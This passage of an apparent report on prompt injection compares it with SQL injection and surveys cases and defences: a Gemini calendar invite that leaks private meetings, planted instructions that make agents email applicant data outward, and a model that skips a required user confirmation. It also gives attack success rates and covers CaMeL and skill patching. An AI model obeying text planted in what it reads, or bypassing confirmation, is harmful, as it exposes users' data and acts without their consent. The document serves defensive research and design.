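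Public records divide the problem in a similar way. Only one of the three Claude Code findings has a CVE, and it concerns the approval of a single website. A reader would learn from it which version to install, but not that two other attacks on the same pipeline came before it. The bounty system still helped by bringing in three reports and closing three working routes to Anthropic's secrets. A vendor can pay for each report and also review the underlying design.

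Meged contrasted this with Google, which called its change an "Update to the Trust Model". He preferred the phrase because it identifies the problem as structural. The advisory gave the phrase some substance, since Google dealt with two failures together, changed a default for every pipeline that used the tool, and accepted that the change would break some of them.

Meged considers a fix structural if the harness checks trust again when it uses something, instead of relying on an earlier label. Google's change to the command list meets that standard, since Gemini CLI now applies the limits in the mode where it used to ignore them. The change to folder trust meets it only partly. The operator now decides whether to trust a folder, which is better than the software assuming it, but still marks the whole folder as safe in advance.

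A coding agent can keep trusting a repository after it becomes unsafe. In August, the researcher Kevin Breen showed that after a developer had trusted a repository in Claude Code, one malicious pull request could add settings that ran commands on the developer's computer before the developer typed anything. Anthropic told him that the tool was working as designed, according to 송. In September, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight more flaws that let configuration files in a received repository run commands via seven coding agents. Four of them had no patch at publication.

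Google's CVE record omits the company's broader wording. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) classifies the flaw as improper input validation, a label that covers many ordinary bugs and does not show that Google had changed what its agent trusts.

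## Why the UK's cyber agency says prompt injection is unlike SQL injection

Microsoft first labelled EchoLeak as command injection and later moved it to the catalogue's general entry for injection, the family that includes SQL injection. The name "prompt injection" encourages comparison with SQL injection. According to *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), written by a member of a team that found prompt injection early, the team called it "command injection" and Simon Willison introduced the present name soon afterwards. Early accounts treated it like SQL injection, as a flaw that arises when a developer joins trusted instructions to untrusted input and the system fails to keep them apart.

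On 8 December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He accepts that the two attacks look alike at first, and he has noticed that many colleagues with a background in web security assume they work the same way. He calls this assumption dangerous because SQL injection has a fix that removes the flaw, and he doubts that prompt injection has one.

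### How a database separates code from data

The web shop's search page was vulnerable because it pasted the visitor's words into a query. Suppose the page lets visitors search by brand. It puts whatever they type between two quotation marks, so a search for Acme produces this:

```sql
SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE brand = 'Acme'
```

The quotation marks tell the database where the brand name begins and ends. A visitor who types O'Neill adds a third:

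```sql
SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE brand = 'O'Neill'
```

The database now reads the brand as the letter O and tries to parse the rest as part of the command. This visitor only gets an error, but an attacker would put working SQL after the extra quotation mark, and the database would run it.

The vendor's repair, which sent the command and the visitor's words separately, is called a parameterised query. The command goes first, with a placeholder where the value belongs:

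```sql
SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE brand = ?
```

From this, the database works out which table to read and what to compare, and leaves a place for one value. The program then supplies O'Neill, and the database looks for a brand with that name. The command is already fixed, so the value can't change it. If an attacker supplies SQL as the value, the database searches for a brand with that text as its name and finds nothing.

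This works without anyone having to recognise the attack. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) conclude that, in general, "detection lost and structure won". They find the same confusion of data with commands in buffer overflows, where an attacker's data spills into the part of memory that controls a program, and in cross-site scripting, where a website displays a visitor's text as live page code. Both have structural defences, such as marking areas of memory as non-executable or encoding text before a page displays it. Their table of fixes for each flaw lists the fix for prompt injection as "open".

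### Why a model has no placeholder

David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score a CV against a job description. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. The model receives the scoring request and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), although the developer thinks of the first as an instruction and the second as data. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'", as the model calculates which token is likely to come next, the software around it adds one to the end, and the process repeats.

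So the model, unlike the database, has no stage at which it fixes the command before processing the CV. David C describes tagging and training as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise treats delimiters and role labels as good practice but not a hard boundary.

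Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this into a proof. A model begins by converting every token into a list of numbers, and it uses the same conversion for everyone's text. The word "send" gets the same numbers whether the operator or a stranger wrote it. Later stages adjust the numbers according to the surrounding text, which may give some clue to a passage's origin. The three researchers ask how reliable that clue could be. If half the material is trusted and half is not, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is

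P = ½ (1 − TV)

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distributions of numbers for trusted and untrusted text differ. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. With a TV of 0.98, even the best possible judge would mislabel one item in a hundred, and only a TV of 1 would allow it to make no errors.

Instructions and data share a vocabulary, so their initial numbers certainly overlap. Pant and colleagues assume that the overlap continues in the later stages, where it matters more. They argue that a model could not process trusted and untrusted text in the same space if the two never overlapped, and they cite published attacks in which meaningless strings of characters changed a model's decisions. These are reasonable grounds for the assumption, but the result depends on it.

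Their main theorem also covers less than its title suggests. It concerns a property they call semantic-faithful control: a model's decision to refuse a request or call a tool should depend on what untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded. They conclude that training cannot guarantee this, because a finite amount of training cannot cover an unlimited number of encodings. But a model that obeyed every request from a stranger, however encoded, would have the property and still be highly vulnerable to prompt injection. The theorem therefore supports David C on disguised instructions but gives him little support on plainly worded ones. It also does not apply to systems in which separate software decides what the model may do.

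David C writes that nobody may ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection, but a little later he writes that the risk "can't be mitigated". The first, more cautious claim fits the evidence better. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on Schneier on Security, calls the problem unsolvable in one paragraph, then concedes that scientists do not know how much of it is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way companies train them.

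### A deputy that can always be confused

David C suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. For example, an office print service might have permission to open every file on a server. An employee who isn't allowed to read the salary list could then get a copy by asking the service to print it.

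A programmer can fix the print service by making it check whether the person asking may open the file, because the service can identify that person. When a model outputs a request to the harness to send an email, nothing in that output reliably shows whether the user, the operator or a stranger's message led to the request. Ravia describes the same situation when comparing EchoLeak to a low-privileged program that borrows the rights of a more privileged one.

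David C concludes that developers should concentrate on what a confused model could do. They should assume that a successful attacker can use every tool the model can use, and limit those tools with deterministic safeguards, which Microsoft also prefers. He recommends that while a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. A model reading mail from strangers would then have no access to tools that the company would not give a stranger.

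He still sees some value in making attacks harder, for instance by marking outside text. He distrusts filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He advises developers to keep logs, since an attacker will probably need several tries and failed tool calls may be an early sign. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, he writes, a language model may be the wrong choice for it.

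David C bases his concern partly on the history of SQL injection. By his account, these attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few were protected, and safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Developers are now adding language models to most applications, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if they do not design for prompt injection.

### The calendar invitation

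The following month, Miggo Security, an application security company, published a case showing that an attacker may need only a calendar invitation. Google's assistant Gemini can read a user's Google Calendar to answer questions about their schedule. Miggo's researchers sent a user an ordinary invitation with a request written in its description. Nothing happened until the user asked Gemini about their schedule. Gemini then read their events, including the invitation, and followed the request.

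Willing (2026), in *A Google Calendar Invite, a Hidden Prompt*, reports that the hidden prompt instructed Gemini to summarise the user's meetings on a particular day, write the summary into a new calendar event and tell the user that the time slot was free. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event and read the details of private meetings in it. Google confirmed and addressed the vulnerability, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, which does not describe the fix.

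The attacker's request was in plain language, and users do ask assistants to summarise a day's meetings and put the result in their calendar. Miggo called the text "syntactically innocuous", meaning that nothing in its form looked suspicious, and harmful only when Gemini carried it out with the user's permissions. In SQL, a programmer can at least identify the character that causes trouble, such as the apostrophe in O'Neill. The invitation contained no such character, and a filter strict enough to block it would also have blocked the user's own requests. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that the attack got past defences meant to detect malicious prompts.

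The data left by equally ordinary routes. EchoLeak's researchers relied on a faulty link filter and a Microsoft service that fetched outside addresses. Gemini created a calendar event, one of the functions Google built into it.

The privilege rule that David C recommends would have stopped this attack, but a strict version would make Gemini less useful. The sender of an invitation may not be allowed to see the recipient's other meetings, so if reading the invitation reduced Gemini to the sender's privileges, it could no longer tell the user what else was on that day. Almost any busy calendar contains invitations from outsiders, so this would happen often. A looser version would let Gemini answer the user but require approval before it writes anything that other people can see. That would keep Gemini useful but add confirmation requests, which users may learn to click through.

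### Three tests for a separate class

A separate class of vulnerability is worth having if defenders learn something from its name that they can't learn from existing names. It should have its own root cause, detection method and remedy.

The strongest argument for treating prompt injection as a separate class is its root cause. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) treats it as a descendant of older injection flaws, since all of them involve a system acting on data as if it were instructions. It differs from cross-site scripting because it works through the meaning of text rather than the structure of code. SQL injection and cross-site scripting also share an ancestor, and security teams still treat them separately, so a common origin does not rule out a separate class. More importantly, SQL offers a way to separate code from data, which the programmer of a vulnerable application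 failed to use, while the developer of an AI assistant has no such method. Under David C's definition of prompt injection, the developer's mistake is to treat the model's answer as though a robust boundary existed inside the prompt.

Detection gives a mixed result, because it can mean spotting an attack or finding a vulnerable product. Spotting attacks clearly differs between prompt injection and SQL injection. Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, wrote in the company's report that application security has largely relied on recognising suspicious patterns, and the invitation had none. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. But filtering for hostile SQL was never the solution to SQL injection either, so this difference is a weaker argument for a new class than it first appears.

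Finding a weak product is more familiar work. OpenAI describes looking for a source, through which an attacker can influence the system, and a sink, an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Security engineers have long traced data through programs this way. A reviewer could have seen, without guessing the wording of an attack, that Gemini read strangers' invitations and could write events that strangers might see. Confirming the flaw is harder because an attack may work only some of the time. OpenAI gives the example of a malicious email that succeeded in half of its tests, so one failed attempt would have been weak evidence that the system was safe.

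A parameterised query removes SQL injection from the page that uses it, while the measures David C recommends for prompt injection only reduce its likelihood or the damage it does. Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea of limiting a program's privileges to the 1970s, along with the idea of a small, separate piece of software that checks every action against a policy. Engineers of conventional software use these measures as a second line of defence behind a proper fix, but prompt injection may have no such fix.

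A type of flaw can be a vulnerability class without having a complete fix. Miessler's *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (2025) makes this point in its subtitle, "Not all vulnerabilities have patches". Pant and colleagues describe roughly three decades of partial protections against buffer overflows before programming languages that prevent the error became a practical answer. Buffer overflows were a named class throughout. This history also makes David C's contrast a little too neat. He lists buffer overflows among the flaws that the right measure solves at the root, but for most of their history engineers managed them with layered protections, much as he advises for prompt injection.

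### Does the method matter?

Some security researchers would classify these attacks by the harm alone. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, writes that injection can be a vulnerability but is "almost never the root cause". He sees it as a way to deliver an attack, and considers the real bug to be whatever the attack then achieves. He used to disagree, and changed his mind partly because the confusion was costing bounty hunters money and leading developers to fix the wrong things. Meged reached a similar view from his work on coding agents. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, also describe injection as only the first step of a longer attack, which may go on to gain privileges, persist and spread to other systems.

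This is sound advice for handling a single report. A developer learns more from "Gemini can copy private meetings into an event that outsiders can see" than from "prompt injection in Gemini", and Miggo described the result as an authorisation bypass. But harm is a poor basis for classifying attacks, because a stolen password, a SQL injection and the calendar invitation can all expose private records yet need different repairs.

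The calendar case also casts doubt on Thacker's claim about root causes. Google intended Gemini to be able to create events, and users presumably wanted that. Not requiring confirmation was arguably a design mistake, but it became a security problem only because Gemini takes instructions from text it reads, including the invitation.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "prompt injection" to mean both a type of weakness and a specific vulnerability. The term can name a weakness shared by many products without fully describing the vulnerability in any one of them. The CVE Program has run into the same difficulty. According to CVE Board minutes, its AI working group found most issues in applications of models, not in the models themselves, and members wanted clearer guidance on telling vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

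### An old problem under a new name

Narisetty and colleagues call prompt injection "an old vulnerability class". Their earliest precedent is the telephone network, which once carried its control tones on the same channel as callers' voices, so callers could forge them. Phone companies moved the signals to a separate channel. David C does not really dispute that prompt injection resembles older flaws. He prefers the term "confused deputy", which is also old, and his post links it to an existing entry in MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses.

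The older theory is useful because it gives engineers a rule that does not depend on the model's judgement. Narisetty and colleagues apply the principle from early computer security that a program may not authorise sensitive actions after reading untrustworthy data. This principle closely resembles the rule from Willison and Bista's exchange. Several research groups have built harnesses around such limits.

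The older view misleads by suggesting that prompt injection can be cleanly fixed. Phone companies could move the control signals because the tones that route calls and the voices on the line have different jobs. An assistant, however, often has to take direction from the material it reads. A user who asks it to follow the steps in a colleague's email wants it to treat that email partly as instructions. Separate software can limit what the assistant does next, but it cannot decide in general which sentences the assistant should follow. The print service, by contrast, had to answer only one question, and it could look up the answer in a list of permissions.

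### Scams as the better comparison

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering, the security term for manipulating someone into giving up information or access. According to Fortune (2025), the company wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, was unlikely ever to be "fully 'solved'".

OpenAI developed the comparison in March 2026 with the example of a customer service worker who can grant refunds. Some customers will lie to or threaten the worker, and the employer does not expect the worker to see through every lie. It caps refunds and flags suspicious messages to limit the damage when the worker is fooled. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to ChatGPT. If the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a separate check either shows the user what would be sent or blocks the transmission.

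The comparison works well for remedies, where it leads to nearly the same advice as David C's. It also fits the malicious email in OpenAI's tests, which would have been a passable attempt to fool a person. The email posed as a routine follow-up on a staffing matter and falsely claimed that the assistant was already authorized to process employee records.

It explains the cause less well. As Miggo described it, the Gemini invitation needed no false story to win the assistant's trust, because Gemini complied with a plain request. A human secretary who found such a request in a stranger's invitation would wonder why it was there. Schneier on Security's essay lists what protects people: instincts about risk, experience of whom to trust, workplace procedures, and the habit of stopping when something feels wrong. People still fall for elaborate deceptions. The essay describes a caller who posed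 as a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search employees, though he needed a long phone call to do it. According to the essay, current models are far more gullible than people.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* argues that the comparison shifts responsibility. It says that companies can train staff to recognise phishing, but only the developer can change a model, and that calling the problem a scam suggests a model's failures are as acceptable as human ones. The criticism applies somewhat to OpenAI's December advice, which asked users to check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. It applies less to the March article, in which OpenAI makes whoever designs the system responsible for limiting damage.

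## Experiments on whether fixes hold

David C expects the available remedies to make prompt injection rarer or less harmful but not to eliminate it. In 2026 developers and academic researchers published enough test results to check that expectation. Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, and they filter what the models read. Researchers have also built harnesses in which planted text cannot determine which action an agent takes, rewritten the instructions that agents load, and restricted what agents may do.

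### What the success rates count

Most of the results are attack success rates, and the same test can yield a small or large figure depending on whether the rate is per attempt or per scenario. In one test from Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a long document of test results) for its model Claude Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts, but at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

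The small figure is the risk from a single planted message, and the large one is the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. Anthropic calls its set-up deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely know exactly what they are attacking and every extra attempt raises the chance of detection. But an attacker can reach many agents with one attempt each by planting text on a public web page. If 10,000 agents read the page, an attack that worked 0.2% of the time would succeed about 20 times.

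It is also hard to convert one kind of figure into the other. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

In another of Anthropic's tests, single attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. The formula predicts a success within 15 attempts about 38% of the time, but Anthropic measured 20.0%. The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder than others, so an attacker who has failed several times is probably facing a hard one. Success rates are comparable only if the testers allowed the same number of attempts.

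### Training the model and filtering its input

The broadest evidence comes from public competitions, which Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes one in which 464 participants made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. About 3% succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked on 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers.

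Newer models resist attacks better, at least at Anthropic. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and its successor, Opus 5, both with extended thinking turned on.

| Setting | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (40 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | 7.03% | 2.09% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Controlling a computer screen (14 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | 7.14% | 5.11% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
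| Web browsing (129 scenarios, 10 attempts each) | 31.5% | 0.08% | 3.70% | 0% |

The safeguards in the first two settings are "probes", which inspect tool output and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. In the browsing test, Anthropic added a second classifier, which blocks risky actions.

The trend in screen control goes back further. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, attackers broke through Claude Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios, so Anthropic probably used the same set. If so, the number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded without safeguards fell from 11 for Opus 4.6 to 7 for Opus 4.8 and 1 for Opus 5.

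The coding figures probably make the newer models look somewhat more resistant than they are, because Anthropic's attacker had practised on earlier models before it attacked the latest ones. Resistance also doesn't rise steadily with capability. In the browsing test, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time without safeguards, compared with 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 was less resistant than Opus 5 to attacks during screen control, and a single figure for each model would hide these differences.

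Switching to another developer's model can change an operator's protection by more than Anthropic's probes did. Anthropic, Gray Swan and others built a newer benchmark with 28 scenarios, for which Anthropic selected 1,130 attacks that had worked well across models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison and came first, but independent figures also put its models near the top. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Gray Swan's own Frontier Hazard Tracker, failing 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run, failed 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds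 a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Attacks typed directly by the user produce much lower failure rates. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses before release. OpenAI says its latest models had already saturated the commonly used tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, and more often when the attack came through tools or outside content. The same model failed 20.0% of the time in Anthropic's comparison.

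Developers who test a fix only against a fixed list of known attacks learn little about how it will hold up against an attacker who changes tactics. Nasr and colleagues showed in October 2025, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, that attackers who adapt can get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Retraining a model on the attacks that testers find does not automatically solve this problem. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool collected 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies.

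The copy trained on more examples did worse. In the worst case, attackers hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The sample is small, and the researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked, but they saw the same pattern in three of four set-ups. They attribute the gap at least partly to repetition in the training examples. Once a tool found a trick that worked, it reworded it thousands of times, so the model learned to resist a few attacks thoroughly.

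The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of everyday agent tasks. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded against up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The agent finished 64.95% of ordinary tasks after training, up from 61.86% before, so it did not become overcautious.

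Filters can interfere with users' tasks much more. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any email or document it flags, including any information the agent needs. Under one attack, it blocked slightly more attempts than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks.

Filters also vary a lot in quality. In Anthropic's tests of its Chrome extension, Opus 4.5 failed 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the older ones and 1.4% with improved ones. Probes did little for Mythos 5 in the coding test. The attack success rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11.

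### CaMeL: deciding the steps before reading the data

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) instead assumed that planted text would sometimes fool a model, and designed the harness so that a fooled model could not choose what the agent does. Their system is called CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain it in *CaMeLoT* (2026) with a small task. The user wants an assistant to find Bob's email address in a team's chat channel and tell him that the meeting is at three.

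1. A first model, the privileged one, sees the user's request but none of the messages. It writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the channel's messages as a value, and the privileged model never reads them.
3. A second model, the quarantined one, reads the messages and returns an email address. It has no tools.
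4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The address inherits the labels of the messages that contained it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call and its labels against the operator's policies, and allows or refuses it.

Suppose a stranger has planted a message in the channel telling assistants to forward the team's files. The message may well mislead the quarantined model, but the model can only return a value where the program expects an address. The program has no line that forwards files, and nothing in the channel can add one, however cleverly the stranger writes. This guarantee is roughly the one a placeholder provides in a database query.

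*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues adapted AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 35 attack goals to teams of agents in which an orchestrator hands out subtasks. They ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it.

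Two older models account for almost all of that 12.9%. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but never against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking this zero to mean that GPT-5.5 is immune. Anthropic's comparison supports them, since its newer set of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time. AgentDojo is now too easy to show how much protection CaMeL adds to a strong model, so the case for using CaMeL with such models rests mainly on its design.

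On a second benchmark, with 112 multi-step professional tasks and no attacker, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. The privileged model must write its whole program before seeing any data, so the researchers first had to document exactly what every tool returns. Without those descriptions, agents using CaMeL did poorly on both benchmarks.

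### What CaMeL's guarantee leaves out

CaMeL protects the sequence of actions much better than the data that flows through it. In the chat example, the stranger could plant a false address for Bob, and the program would run exactly as written but send the message to the wrong person. The policies are meant to catch this, but someone has to write them, and strict ones can block legitimate requests. Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample rule that the assistant must never send a direct message to an untrusted recipient. Because Bob's address comes from the channel, the rule would treat it as untrusted and reject the user's request even if nobody had tampered with the address.

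Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without policies, because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary and would have shaped the results. Their figures therefore measure only the protection of the agent's actions. Planted text can also determine which of a program's existing branches runs. For example, if the program sends a report to one of two teams depending on what a document says, whoever writes the document can choose which team receives the report.

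A harder problem appears when agents give each other work. In one demonstration with three agents, all running CaMeL, a user asked an orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction. The orchestrator then pasted the summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to a notifications agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model took the planted instruction as genuine, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers call this "boundary laundering", and it accounted for every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL in their tests.

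Their extension, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter refuses any request whose instruction depends on something a tool returned. With this change, none of the 949 attacks succeeded on any model, and the task completion rate fell by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest models. The interpreter's rule is the important part. The researchers also told the orchestrator to keep the two channels apart, but CaMeL's premise is that a harness shouldn't rely on a model following such advice.

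CaMeL examines each tool call as it happens, so it can't easily enforce a rule about a whole task, such as requiring the agent to close every ticket it opens. It may also detect a forbidden step only after doing most of the work. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds checks before anything runs. It turns the program into a simplified map of every path it could take and checks that map against the rules. If it finds a violation, it sends the offending path back to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program. Because the map simplifies loops, CaMeLoT will sometimes block a safe program. It keeps CaMeL's separation between the two models.

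### Rewriting the instructions an agent loads

Some vulnerabilities are in text that an agent is supposed to obey, such as a skill. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a user's request matches it. People download skills from public catalogues. A careless author might tell the agent to run whatever code a contributor submits, which gives any contributor control of the agent. An editor can fix this flaw by rewriting the instructions.

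In *SKILLSECURER*, Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that uses a language model to find such flaws and propose a corrected version. They ran it on 954 popular skills from the catalogue skills.sh, and it produced 289 findings across 168 of them. Three reviewers examined 100 of the findings. At least two confirmed 84, and all three confirmed 68. Most of the rest relied on an attacker controlling something, with no evidence in the skill that they could. The reviewers considered the confirmed flaws to be oversights and found no deliberate attacks.

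The tool produced a complete patch for 75 of the 84 confirmed findings. The reviewers judged 65 of these effective and 10 ineffective, a success rate of 86.7%. Counting the nine findings without a complete patch as failures lowers the rate to 77%. Eight of those nine came from two very long skills.

"Effective" here means that reviewers judged, from reading the patch, that it addressed the reported risk. They did not run the skill, so the figure does not establish that an agent would behave safely or that the skill still worked. The ten rejected patches typically removed only part of the risk, relied on unenforceable instructions, or restricted the skill too much.

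A separate experiment did run patched skills, though only five. Mecca and colleagues planted attacks in material the skills were meant to read, such as tickets and web pages, and tried each skill with six models. The attacks worked in 13 of 30 runs on the original skills and in 3 of 30 after patching. Patching stopped the attacks on two skills with every model. A third skill had resisted the attacks with all six models before it was patched, so its results could not show whether the patch worked.

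Two of the three remaining failures involved a skill that could forward a user's login code to a third party. The patch prohibited this in the troubleshooting section, but two DeepSeek models went straight to the publishing step and never reached that section. Mecca and colleagues conclude that a patch has to change the instruction or command that the agent will actually use. The experiment tested each pairing of model and skill once, so a pairing that looked safe might fail on another try.

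Rewriting was also harder than finding the flaws. In controlled tests, the tool found all 345 injections planted in skills. Mecca and colleagues generated 180 of these and took the other 165 from Skill-Inject, an independent benchmark they had also used to choose the tool's underlying model.

### Limits on actions, and asking first

The third failure after patching shows a weakness in relying on the model to ask for confirmation. The skill gave outsiders a way into a browser session where the user was already logged in, and the patch told the agent to show a warning and wait for the user to agree. DeepSeek V4 Flash skipped this step and ran the script immediately. It could do so because the step was only an instruction. If the harness had held the action until the user clicked a button, the model could not have skipped the confirmation.

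Anthropic's browsing test comes closest to measuring a limit that software enforces. Its "auto mode" combines the probes with a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call before it runs. Auto mode cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% of attempts to 0.08%, and on Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero. All attempts on Opus 5 also failed, which led The Decoder to run the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

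Zero successes in 1,290 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.2%. Without the safeguards, Opus 5 failed 3.70% of the time. Anthropic reports only the combined effect of the probes and the action classifier, so these figures don't show how much blocking actions achieved by itself. The classifier also relies on a model's judgement about risk, which a sufficiently strange attack might fool, while a fixed permission doesn't depend on such a judgement.

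Fixed permissions have limits too. Mecca and colleagues gave each skill only the tools and permissions its job required, and 13 of 30 attacks still worked. A skill that publishes posts needs an account that can publish them, and an attacker who controls the skill can use the same account. Narrow permissions would have kept the attacker away from everything else on the machine, so David C's advice to limit what a confused model could do is sensible. But Mecca and colleagues and Anthropic measured only whether attacks succeeded, so their experiments do not show how much damage that advice prevents.

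Many of the published tests also target models in a test environment instead of finished products with their usual permissions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has set up a three-week public bug bounty, sponsored by several developers, against production agent harnesses. The bounty should give better evidence of how well permissions and confirmation steps hold up.

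### Which remedies are patches

Training and filtering are mitigations that lower the chance of a planted instruction working, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. The model still reads instructions and data in one sequence. A developer can release a new model or classifier with a version number, much like a patch, but the release only changes how often planted instructions work.

CaMeL is harder to classify because whether it is a mitigation or a patch depends on how the flaw is defined. If the flaw is that a model follows planted text, CaMeL is a mitigation, since its quarantined model is as easy to fool as before. It is a patch if the flaw is that a stranger's text can add an action to an agent's plan, which CaMeL prevents. The second definition is more useful to the company that builds the agent, which can change its harness but may not be able to retrain the model. Multi-CaMeL followed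 the usual course of a software repair. The researchers traced about nine successful attacks to one fault, changed the interpreter and reran the same tests, and none of the attacks worked.

A rewritten skill may be a patch or a mitigation. Changing an unsafe command that the agent always runs is a patch, because the unsafe command is gone. Adding a warning is a mitigation, because it works only if the model finds the warning and follows it. Similarly, removing a harness's ability to send mail is a patch against attacks that need to send mail, while adding a classifier that usually stops suspicious mail is a mitigation.

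The claim that code cannot fix prompt injection is therefore true of the model but not of the agent. Nobody has published a change that makes a model reliably ignore instructions in what it reads, and the best results in 2026 still leave a small failure rate that attackers can exploit by trying many times. But ordinary software can guarantee that certain planted instructions will not affect what the agent does.

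Unlike most older repairs, the guarantee comes with a loss of function. The web shop lost nothing when its developer separated the query from the visitor's words, but an agent using CaMeL completes noticeably fewer tasks. The loss was smaller for the strongest models, so it may shrink. It will probably not reach zero, because some tasks, such as following the steps in a colleague's email, require an agent to read a document before it can plan anything.

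## The CWE catalogue's entry for prompt injection

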